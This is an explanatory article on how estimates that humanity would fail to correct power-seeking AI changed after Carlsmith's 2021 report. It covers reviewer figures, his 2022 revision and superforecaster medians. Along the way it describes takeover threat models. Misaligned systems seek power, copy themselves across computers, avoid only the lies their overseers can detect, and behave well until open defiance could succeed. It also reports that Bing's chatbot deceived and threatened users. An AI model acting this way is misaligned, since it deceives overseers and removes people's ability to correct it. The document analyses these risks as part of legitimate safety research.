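# How estimates that humanity would fail to correct power-seeking AI have changed since 2022

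## The correction step and the numbers given for it in 2021 and early 2022

Some researchers worry that companies or governments will build AI systems that plan and act on their own and pursue goals their makers never intended. They fear these systems will take power from people, since power helps with almost any goal. The danger depends partly on how people respond when things start to go wrong. Regulators ground faulty aircraft, and companies recall faulty cars. If AI systems began stealing money or seizing infrastructure, people might well stop them too, and the damage would be serious but limited.

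*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joe Carlsmith, was an early attempt to estimate the probability that humanity would fail to correct power-seeking AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the danger into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. The fifth, the correction step, is that humanity would fail to stop power-seeking AI that had already done great harm.

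The argument is about AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions in pursuit of objectives. And they have strategic awareness, meaning that their model includes a reasonably accurate picture of what they could gain by getting and keeping power over humans.

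| Step | What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
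| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment (the correction step) | This power-seeking grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

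Each percentage after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. The 40% for the correction step therefore applies only to a world in which people have built APS systems, deployed misaligned ones and suffered more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's numbers give that world a probability of about 14%. He expected people to regain control more often than not in that world.

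The product is sensitive to the fifth number, the probability that correction fails. With the other five held fixed, a value of 95% would give an overall estimate of about 12%, and a value of 0.5% would give less than 0.1%. Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the precise numbers. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the six steps, and he reported that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A later shift of a few points, by him or by anyone with similarly loose numbers, is therefore weak evidence of a change of view unless they give reasons for it.

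### What Carlsmith meant by correction

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. This is easy in some cases, such as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to get rid of.

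Some earlier writing had concentrated on a sudden leap in capabilities, or on a single AI that improves itself and then takes over. Carlsmith assumes neither. He thinks speed matters because it determines how long people have to react, but that gradual scenarios can also be seriously dangerous, and that many competing systems could shut humans out as surely as a single one could. He compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, which are powerless even though no single human or human institution rules the world.

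He also takes the obstacles facing a power-seeking system seriously. How far hacking skill gets it depends on the defences of the day, which AI may have strengthened. Chip factories cost billions of dollars. New weapons may need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which are hard to hide. A misaligned system may also face other misaligned systems with different goals. Because of these obstacles, a system that seeks power may not get it, which gives humans a chance to correct it.

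The first opportunity comes with warning shots, early and containable cases of misaligned power-seeking that alert people to the problem. Carlsmith expects some because weak systems are easier to control and worse at predicting when they will be caught, so they should misbehave where people can see it. Developers may also try to provoke such behaviour in contained tests. A system that lies to its operators or breaks out of a test environment is evidence that the training methods behind it do not work, and getting that evidence early leaves more time to act on it.

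Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it overoptimistic to rely on warning shots, even if capabilities grow slowly. People may notice a problem without solving it, and a hasty fix can hide it. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. A more capable system can also better foresee which attempts its overseers would catch, so visible misbehaviour should become rarer as systems improve, whether or not their goals have improved. People could then conclude that earlier models misbehaved only because they were less capable. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the understanding a system needs to see that power is useful may be close to the understanding it needs to avoid getting caught, in which case the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never occur.

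Some developers understand the warning and go ahead anyway, for profit or for an advantage over a rival, which puts pressure on careful developers to do the same. Carlsmith compares this problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began high-level discussions in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect because harm from AI could be quicker, more direct and easier to trace.

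Carlsmith describes corrective feedback loops, in which a failure changes the conditions under which people build and use the next systems. Companies recall products, legislatures pass laws, governments sign agreements, and engineers tighten their standards. A large, frightening failure could even bring worldwide bans that would be unthinkable in calmer times. As a precedent, he cites nuclear accidents, which contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, though he suspects these reductions did more harm than good. He also believes that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation of nuclear weapons than has occurred. Another of his examples is human cloning, which has remained off-limits mainly for ethical reasons, although a naive look at the incentives might have suggested otherwise.

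Such loops take time, and rapid growth in capabilities would leave little, especially if AI systems were doing much of the work of improving AI. Fast growth would also disrupt society just when it needed to respond, and would make a lead of a few months a larger advantage. Gradual growth would allow more time, but careful developers would still lose ground to careless ones if safe systems cost more or performed worse than risky ones, a penalty that researchers call an alignment tax. So would people trying to use trustworthy AI to contain untrustworthy AI. Some failures may also go unnoticed after deployment. A system with long-term goals has reason to behave well while open defiance is likely to fail, but that may change later, for instance once other misaligned systems have disrupted society enough.

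Carlsmith concludes from this that patching individual failures will probably not be enough. A lasting correction would have to change at least one of the causes of the failures: the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy regardless, or the number of actors able to take the risk. He also briefly considers an outcome in which humans cannot dislodge the AI systems but compromise and share power with them. This would fall short of the disempowerment in the fifth step, but he doubts that it would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to want more power.

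Carlsmith argued only briefly for 40%. He reasoned that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the complete disempowerment of humanity and need not lead to it, particularly if capabilities grow slowly. But a world that has reached the fourth step has already failed in several ways, and he thought its prospects "dire". The trillion-dollar threshold is fairly low. He cites figures of about $770 billion for the cost of Chernobyl and about $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone.

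Much of the correction that Carlsmith hopes for would happen before that threshold, so the fifth number does not include it. He gave a 35% chance that failures on this scale would not occur even if alignment proved difficult, partly because he expected a good number of warning shots first and thought people might respond to them adequately. Someone who trusts society to react early can account for that in the fourth step and still be pessimistic about the fifth.

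### The first reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft. Carlsmith published the reviews he had permission to share, with a table of their numbers, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Most reviewers filled in a questionnaire, and its wording of the correction step appears in the copies completed by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) and Ben Garfinkel, both titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Reviewers had to suppose that the first four steps had come true and then give the probability that the misaligned power-seeking would scale "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity".

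Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, wrote free-form remarks instead. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) mainly used a shorter, three-step version of the argument, whose last step merges damage, disempowerment and catastrophe, so Carlsmith's table has no separate correction figure for him. Later in the comments, however, Soares gave off-the-cuff numbers for all six steps, including 95% for the fifth.

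| Reviewer | Correction-failure probability | Overall estimate for 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% |
| Ben Levinstein (from July 2023) | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 64% | 9% |
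| David Wallace | 75% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland (from October 2022) | 80% | 30% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 65% |
| Soares | 95%, off the cuff | above 77% |

Carlsmith added the reviews by Lifland and Levinstein later. Of the ten earlier reviewers, six thought correction was less likely than he did. Three of those six still gave a lower overall estimate than his 5%, because they thought the world would probably never reach the fifth step. Wallace, a philosopher, gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. The anonymous software engineer gave high-impact failures a 10% chance, because they were optimistic that warning shots and feedback loops would prevent them, but gave disempowerment a 90% chance if such failures happened anyway. This reviewer was quite confident in correction if it came early, although a reader who saw only the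 90% would conclude the opposite.

The reviewers also had different outcomes in mind. Garfinkel found Carlsmith's discussion of correction reasonably persuasive but was unsure what counted as disempowerment beyond dramatic cases such as everyone's death. He thought the chances of correcting course probably depended on whether disempowerment came through one disaster or gradually, with AI systems removing a little human agency each year. Carlsmith replied that he was more hopeful about people noticing and stopping the gradual version. He put most weight on two other scenarios, one in which some AI systems gain an overwhelming advantage, and one in which misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways over perhaps less than five years, without any coordinated revolt. Aschenbrenner mostly counted disempowerment that would be catastrophic and left out milder cases. His 20%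 therefore covers a somewhat narrower set of outcomes than Carlsmith's 40%, which may explain part of the gap.

### Why some reviewers trusted correction

Thorstad, a philosopher, gave the lowest precise figure. According to Carlsmith's summary of his review, he was sceptical about permanent disempowerment and wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power. He had also given the third step, alignment difficulty, a probability of 0.1%. His figure for correction therefore applies to a world he considered close to impossible, and it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

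Aschenbrenner gave a more detailed argument. He wrote that a misaligned system would appear in a world already crowded with powerful actors that keep one another in check. His example of a misaligned agent was China, which had the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military but had still not taken over. He expected other AI systems to supply further defences, such as specialised programs that block hacking. Computing power would be a physical bottleneck, since a navy could stop shipments of chips and missiles could destroy a rogue system's data centres. He also thought modern societies were, if anything, far too cautious about new technology, and cited the mid-pandemic suspension of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over very rare side effects. He thought catastrophe would require either an explosive jump in capabilities or many systems deceiving people in a correlated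 way over years. He found the second implausible, but wanted more research on both.

Carlsmith answered point by point in the same document. He argued that competition among AI systems protects humans only if humans can still compete. He imagined a world in which very powerful systems, each maximising clicks on a different website, hold one another in check, but people no longer matter to the outcome. Cyber-defence and control over chips seemed to him to be temporary fixes unless someone also learned to build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. He also noted that training takes the most computing power, so a trained system might pose a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips.

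That last reply considerably weakens the missile example. It weakens the broader point about rivals less, because Carlsmith himself expected that a slow transition involving many parties would bring complicated bargaining between humans and AI systems that were not yet overwhelmingly strong, and he called this a source of comfort. Much of the two men's remaining disagreement was about how long temporary fixes would hold, and neither had evidence from actual incidents to settle it.

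### Why others did not

Soares had two reasons for his 95%. He thought that very few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to kill everyone. He argued that the usefulness of thinking can jump as its quality slowly rises. For example, six-year-olds may achieve nothing in a million hours of work on a problem that fourteen-year-olds would solve in the same time. Developers might therefore pass through the dangerous but survivable range in a weekend, in which case large warning shots would be rare and society would get little practice.

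Soares also expected society to waste any warning it did get. He called Covid-19 a "10 trillion dollar warning shot about pandemics" and predicted that governments would not even stop gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. If they could not overrule a handful of academics, he saw no reason to expect them to restrain a hugely profitable industry. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He also described a hypothetical case in which a rogue AI kills 50 million people before an extreme effort brings it under control. After that, he thought, it would be easy to imagine research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds but doubted that it would ever happen, because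 only a narrow range of AI capability would produce it.

Kokotajlo, who also gave 95%, reasoned similarly. According to Carlsmith's summary, he held that much of the optimism depends on warning shots, that there are many ways of not getting suitable ones, and that civilisation's response would probably be inadequate. He also expected APS systems far sooner, with a median of 2030. Lifland, who later gave 80%, objected to how Carlsmith had framed the problem. People have to reach a stable state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems, because after one is stopped another developer may build the next. Lifland thought that readers who picture a single failure tend to underrate how hard this is.

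Aschenbrenner and Soares drew opposite lessons from the same pandemic, but their examples are compatible because they concern different tasks. Regulators who suspend a vaccine block one product that they already have authority over. Ending gain-of-function research would require many governments to give it up together and not resume it. Correction after a trillion dollars of damage would probably require both. Aschenbrenner's evidence makes it likely that authorities would shut down the system at fault. Soares's bears on whether they could prevent the next one, which Carlsmith considered essential to a lasting solution.

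Soares also objected to the method itself, because a person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain at each of six steps will end up near one in 64, or about 1.5%, whatever the subject. He thought the later probabilities should be much more extreme, because a world that has already gone through several steps probably has some common cause pushing it through the rest. The correction step is an obvious candidate for a more extreme probability. People who have let failures reach a trillion dollars have presumably ignored earlier warnings, and whatever made them do so is likely still at work. Carlsmith defended separating claims on which reasonable people can disagree independently. But he wrote that he was sympathetic to the idea of a narrow band between great damage and total loss, and that he had been thinking about revising his probability for the fifth step to reflect a closer link between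 the two. This would have raised it above 40%, but he did not give a new figure.

### Revisions and fresh estimates

If Carlsmith had named a new figure, it would have been a revision, meaning a new answer by the same person or group to the same question. A fresh estimate comes from different people or answers a differently worded question, so it can differ from an earlier number without anybody having changed their mind. Garfinkel's 30% is a fresh estimate, and it shows only that he trusted correction somewhat more than Carlsmith did.

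An average can change even when nobody revises their estimate. The nine first-batch reviewers with a figure for the correction step in Carlsmith's table gave a mean of about 47%. After he added Lifland and Levinstein, the mean was about 50%, though none of the original nine had changed their estimates. The superforecasters who later gave this step a far lower probability were also new people, not earlier reviewers revising their estimates.

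An overall estimate can change while the estimate for the correction step stays the same. In May 2022, Carlsmith revised his own overall estimate up to above 10%. That rise could have come from expecting APS systems sooner, expecting alignment to be harder, or trusting correction less, and the total alone does not show which.

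## May 2022: Carlsmith raises his overall estimate from 5% to above 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a short author's note to the report's abstract, introduction and chapter on probabilities, writing that his overall estimate had risen since April 2021 and was now above 10%. In the chapter on probabilities he wrote that his estimates "have shifted", in the plural, but he gave a new number only for the total. He left the six original percentages unchanged, including the 40% for humanity failing to correct power-seeking AI.

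Carlsmith revised his overall estimate for 2070, not any published figure for the chance that humanity would fail to correct power-seeking AI. The new estimate, "above 10%", gives no upper limit.

Two months earlier, Carlsmith had said a little more in a lecture for the group Harvard Effective Altruism. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2022), he went through the six percentages from 2021 and told the audience that he had since raised his numbers, "especially for premises two through five". His overall estimate was already above 10%, but he had not pinned down his current numbers. The fifth premise is the correction step, so this is direct evidence that he had become less confident in correction. He had also become more worried about incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, and he did not say how much each contributed to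 the rise. The remark counts against the explanation that he had merely come to expect APS systems sooner, since timelines are the first premise.

Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, introduced a shorter version of the report by quoting its conclusion, where Carlsmith calls it "plausible that whatever efforts we make to contain and correct the problem will fail". The quoted passage gives no figures for the individual steps, only the overall estimate, which is again greater than 10%. The 2023 forum post *Summary*, whose author asked Carlsmith for feedback, also reports only the overall estimate. The shorter version was written for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, so the estimate in that book may be at least two years older than the book.

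Carlsmith gives no new probability that humanity would fail to correct power-seeking AI in the note, the lecture or the conclusion of the shorter version. The word "plausible" is too vague to imply one, since it could describe 40% as well as 80%.

In the lecture, Carlsmith described the fifth step as one point where humanity might respond effectively. But when someone in the audience suggested that Covid-19 had been a useful warning shot, he doubted its effect even on pandemic policy. Governments' responses had disappointed people he knew who worked on preventing the next pandemic. He thought an AI that broke out of a laboratory and stole cryptocurrency would get attention, and one that killed people would get much more. He was less sure that attention would lead to measures strong enough to stop the problem from recurring on a larger scale. His best guess was that people would be well aware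 of the danger and carry on regardless. This is close to what Soares had argued in his review, and it would support a figure above 40%, but Carlsmith did not present it as the reason for his revision.

### Which steps could account for the rise

The 2021 numbers put some limits on what could have changed. The table below raises one probability at a time and keeps the other five at their 2021 values.

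| Step | 2021 probability | Overall estimate if this step were certain | Probability needed for 10% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% | not reachable |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | not reachable |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 78% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | not reachable |
| Disempowerment (the correction step) | 40% | 12.8% | 78% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | not reachable |

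Raising the probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 to 100% would not have brought the product to 10%. Only alignment difficulty or correction failure could have done that alone, and either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. Even someone certain that correction will fail cannot get much above 10% if they keep the other five numbers.

If several numbers moved, as Carlsmith said, none of them needs to have moved far. Adding ten percentage points to each of steps two to five gives a product of 10.4%, with correction failure at only 50%. Even if correction failure stays at 40%, raising incentives to 90%, alignment difficulty to 60% and high-impact failures to 80% gives 10.7%. The lecture is evidence against this second combination, but the total does not rule it out.

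Carlsmith also calls the product of the six probabilities a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy a misaligned one by accident. In 2021 he allowed a percentage point or two for such cases. If he still did so in 2022, the product had to be only 8% or 9% for the total to reach 10%, and raising the probability of correction failure to between 62% and 70% would have been enough by itself.

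He may also have come to give the other scenarios more weight. In 2021, replying to readers under the forum post that introduced the report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that he did not see the main other scenarios as making up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the overall estimate would reach 10% without any change to the six steps, whose product was 5%. His remark about premises two to five makes this unlikely to be the full explanation, but the possibility means that nobody can derive a figure for correction from "above 10%".

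### The reason he gave a year later

Carlsmith explained the change in a May 2023 essay about how beliefs about AI risk should change over time. Dividing his overall 5% by the 65% he gave to timelines yields a risk of about 8% once APS systems can be built. He was therefore predicting that, when faced with perhaps billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that things would turn out all right. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. With the timelines figure unchanged, an overall estimate above 10% requires a risk of more than about 15% given APS systems.

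He wrote that he had realised this fairly soon after publishing the report. He named no event, experiment or paper that changed his mind. The revision came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the public reaction to ChatGPT cannot have caused it. He asked himself whether he had since received enough worrying evidence to justify more than doubling his estimate. He answered that perhaps he had, but that perhaps he had simply been wrong the first time.

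This reason concerns steps two to six together and does not single out correction. Most of the reassurance in his 2021 numbers came from earlier in the argument. Given APS systems, those numbers imply a 79% chance that high-impact failures never happen, because the incentives are weak, alignment is manageable or people avoid deploying dangerous systems. They imply a further 12.5% chance that such failures happen and people correct them. (The small remainder of the 92% is disempowerment that turns out not to be catastrophic.) Somebody who thinks 92% is too high could therefore lower mainly the 79%, without becoming more pessimistic about humanity's chances after a trillion dollars of damage. Losing trust in how people react to early warning shots could also lower the 79% without changing the fifth number.

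A reader had already raised a version of this problem with Carlsmith in the 2021 discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The reader pointed out that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen before 2070, which seemed like a lot, and asked what the world would have to look like for the claim to be even plausibly true. Carlsmith replied that he took the worry seriously and was open to 5% being too low, but that at times it also seemed too high to him. He thought the strangeness of such confidence settled little without a look at the actual evidence. He also put low and high values into all six steps and got a range of about 0.1% to about 40%, which already included figures above 10%.

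His later reason is a narrower form of the same objection. It concerns only confidence in safety after APS systems become possible, so it excludes any reassurance from the possibility that they won't arrive. Carlsmith credited Kokotajlo, the reviewer who put the probability of correction failure at 95%, with pointing out some of this to him years earlier.

Expecting to feel more afraid later may not be a reason to raise an estimate now. Carlsmith considered the case of a person with a phobia of flying, who can predict that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but who should not raise their estimate in advance. He thought AI was different because his future self would have seen far more of the technology, and because a word like "superintelligence" is hard to take in from a distance. He accepted that if his future self looked at advanced AI and felt calmer, he should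 count that too. His judgement about whose intuitions to trust seems reasonable, but it adds no new information about how governments or companies would behave after a disaster.

In the lecture, Carlsmith also raised Soares's concern that splitting an argument into many steps lowers the overall estimate. He had tried to check for this in a 2021 appendix by rewriting the argument with three premises, assigning 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty, and 20% to misaligned systems disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. The result was again about 5%. His 20% for the last premise was slightly lower than the 25% implied by multiplying the three steps it replaced, so the shorter form did not make him more pessimistic. However, he noted that he had grown used to thinking in six steps by then, which weakens the check.

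### How far an estimate should be expected to move

The essay's more general subject was whether a person can reasonably expect to become more worried later. Carlsmith explained that a careful reasoner can sometimes predict the direction of their next change of mind, although many people believe this should never be possible. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become slightly more confident. The 99% chance of a small rise in confidence is balanced by a 1% chance of a very large fall. The laws of probability require only that the average of someone's possible future estimates, weighted by their likelihood, equal the present estimate.

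This limits how likely an estimate should be to rise. It should have at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. If a person at 5% thought there was a 60% chance of later being at 10% or more, their average future estimate would be at least 6%, so their current estimate should already be at least 6%.

Carlsmith's own estimate doubled or slightly more than doubled, which he should have thought less likely than not in 2021. That is a mild failure at worst. A fair number of people who reason perfectly well will see an estimate double, and one such case is not enough to tell whether the person met surprising evidence or started with a number that was too low.

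The limit is much tighter for very low estimates. Someone who holds Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million, should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever finding evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. (Thorstad has since called the number too generous, and doubts that estimating AI risk is a sensible method.) Likewise, someone 99.99% sure of doom should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

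Carlsmith gave an example about GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, to show how people break the rule without noticing. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so their estimate today should be 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and hard to picture, so they may guess that seeing a frighteningly capable GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, and they report 18% today. When the model arrives, they jump to 50%, even though it is as capable as they expected. Carlsmith thought he had made this kind of mistake with his 5% estimate.

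### The river and the waterfall

Some people should nevertheless expect to grow more worried. Carlsmith illustrated this with an example from Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, they will see an all-clear sign after one mile. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign, which would raise their risk to 10%. They can therefore predict that their fear will probably rise, even though they will probably survive.

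Carlsmith thought that someone fairly relaxed about AI might believe that APS systems will probably arrive and will probably be safe, but that no good evidence of their safety will come in advance. This person's worry should rise as the systems get closer, and fall later if the danger proves to be small.

However, removing all doubt about timelines would raise Carlsmith's overall estimate only from 5.1% to 7.9%. To go above 10%, he had to change his mind about at least one of steps two to six. The same limit applies to anyone whose overall estimate has climbed as AI has improved. If it has risen by more than timelines can explain, something else must have changed, but not necessarily their view of whether humanity would correct power-seeking AI.

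### ChatGPT, Bing and Auto-GPT

Carlsmith saw a good deal of AI progress between revising his estimate and writing the essay. He had expected language models to improve quickly. He did not think the systems released around then should have surprised him much, given his considered beliefs, but part of him was surprised when he first used one. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot deceived, manipulated and threatened some users. Carlsmith did not think this was the kind of deception that matters most, but he hardly considered it good news. He also saw people build Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT, programs that set language models to work on the internet with little supervision, and heard the head of Microsoft declare that a race with Google was starting.

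He wrote that these months had made the danger feel concrete and that at a gut level he was more worried. He suspected that much of this added worry was a mistake, because people concerned about AI, including him, had long predicted most of what happened. He also mentioned a reassuring surprise, that the wider world had shown more sympathy for such concerns than some pessimists had expected. Of the developments he listed, this one bears most clearly on correction, since people who take a danger seriously are more likely to act on it. The essay did not revise his overall estimate or his figure for any step.

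### Readers' objections

Several readers thought Carlsmith had inferred too much from the direction in which estimates move. He had suggested that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards the truth, so someone who doubts the danger but keeps getting more worried should treat that as a warning sign. One reader replied that this fails in simple cases. Someone who sees a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until 2050, and none after that, should become less worried with each safe year. Someone who expects AI to stall, but is sure of disaster if it doesn't, should become more worried with each year of progress. Carlsmith's own river example makes a similar point, and he had offered his suggestion only as a general tendency. Still, the objection shows that a steady trend in someone's estimates is poor evidence of bad reasoning unless one knows what they expected to see and when.

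Another reader, drawing on macroeconomics, noted that interest rate expectations in financial markets seem to shift in predictable directions. The reader argued that this can happen even when forecasters are perfectly rational, if what they are forecasting has a slowly changing component. If AI progress has such a component, a long run of upward revisions might reflect forecasters slowly learning about it.

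A third objection was that recent progress had been less predictable than Carlsmith implied. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people calculated that at this rate a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, and concluded that progress would have to slow before then. According to this reader, the doubling time was between six and ten months, and developers were getting more out of each unit of computing power than anyone had thought. People who had expected a slowdown therefore had good reason to change their minds. This would justify a higher figure for timelines, but raising that figure would add less than three percentage points to Carlsmith's overall estimate.

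The sharpest criticism concerned how his estimate changed with his mood. In the lecture, Carlsmith said it could reach 40% or more, well above the range he had reported in 2021. In the essay, he suggested that such swings might be acceptable as long as they averaged out. A reader replied with an example. If someone updates as probability theory requires, their estimate has at most a two-thirds chance of rising from 20% to 30%, and then at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of going up and down ten times in a row is therefore less than half a percent. Carlsmith accepted the reader's point that anyone who expects to keep swinging like this is not responding to evidence as the theory requires.

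Carlsmith himself had warned against pressing the theory too hard. A person asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10<sup>50</sup> and a moment later one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Under the rule, this is an enormous and almost impossible revision, but the person has only made up two numbers. Carlsmith thought debates about AI risk were more meaningful than that. He still advised people who found an old estimate badly wrong to say so and move straight to the better one, even if the jump made their earlier self look like a poor forecaster.

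## August 2022 to May 2023: superforecasters put correction failure at 5%

In 2022 Carlsmith said he had become less confident that humanity would correct power-seeking AI, but he gave no new figure. The next estimates came from superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, often about politics. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked them to review Carlsmith's report and put probabilities on its six steps. By May 2023, their median probability that humanity would fail to correct power-seeking AI after it had done a trillion dollars of damage was 5%, compared with Carlsmith's 40% in 2021.

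The 5% is a new estimate rather than a revision of an earlier one. But the superforecasters were asked about the correction step in almost the same words that the earlier reviewers saw, so their figure is more useful here than most later ones.

### Two rounds of forecasts

The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed that November, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding. It lists a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for the review and some extra forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

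Good Judgment collected the first answers in September 2022 from 21 superforecasters. It classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. The superforecasters worked in isolation, and 17 later agreed to publish their written reviews. They completed a survey very similar to the earlier reviewers'. According to the instructions in Garfinkel's copy of that earlier survey, reviewers needed to give only rough probabilities, and the claims were imprecisely defined.

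The first-round median for the correction step was 13.5%, or 12% if we include one forecaster who wrote "less than .5%" instead of a number. Two of the 21 forecasters gave figures above Carlsmith's 40%, and one gave exactly 40%. Expertise in AI made little difference, with a median of 13.5% among experts and 10% among non-experts. The eleven earlier reviewers with a figure in Carlsmith's table had a median of 50%.

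Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters added their own forecasts. In May 2023 the company reopened the questions for a last round of changes, then took the median of everyone's most recent forecast, which was 5% for correction failure.

Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people became more worried about AI. The figures cannot establish whether seeing these models made superforecasters more confident in correction, because the forecasters had also heard each other's arguments and the group had grown.

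The growth of the group could account for the whole change. In the first round, eight forecasters gave less than 5% for the correction step, one gave exactly 5% and twelve gave more. If four newcomers had given less than 5%, the median would have dropped to 5% without any of the original 21 changing their answers. Carlsmith published individual figures only from the first round, so readers cannot tell from them which forecasters, if any, changed their answers.

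### The six figures beside Carlsmith's

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith's figure divided by the May 2023 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment (the correction step) | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 |
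| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 25 |
| Overall estimate as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 5 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Multiplied together, their final medians give a 42% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to build them and that safe ones will be much harder to build, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's figures. The group's low total therefore comes from its estimates for the later steps.

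After the fourth step, the superforecasters' medians imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, still close to Carlsmith's 14%. After the correction step, the figures are 0.5% and 5.4%.

Carlsmith's product is about 25 times as large as the superforecasters', and the correction step alone contributes a factor of 8, far more than any other step. If the superforecasters had used his 40% for that step and kept their other five medians, their product would have been 1.7%, while using their 5% would have lowered his to 0.6%.

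The last step contributes a further factor of 2.4, some of which may arise because people pictured different outcomes. In a 2021 reply to Garfinkel, Carlsmith said he counted as disempowerment futures in which nobody persecutes humans but they are deprived of resources and opportunities they might otherwise have had, particularly on a cosmic scale. Someone can agree that this is disempowerment and still not consider a comfortable life on Earth a catastrophe. In the first round, nine superforecasters gave the last step a probability of at least 95%, while others gave it 5%, 6% or 0.1%.

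Between the two rounds, the superforecasters' stated overall median rose from 0.3% to 1%, while their median for correction failure fell from 13.5% to 5%. The higher overall estimate therefore does not show that they had lost trust in correction. By 2023, the fairer comparison for their 1% was Carlsmith's revised overall estimate of above 10%.

### Why the group said 1% when its answers multiply to 0.2%

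The superforecasters' stated overall estimate is almost five times the product of their medians. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because multiplying the median for each step doesn't necessarily give the median overall estimate. Suppose three people forecast an event that takes two steps. One gives the steps 80% and 10%, another gives 10% and 80%, and the last gives 10% to both. The median for each step is 10%, and 10% of 10% is 1%. But two of the three people think the event has an 8% chance, so the median overall estimate is 8%.

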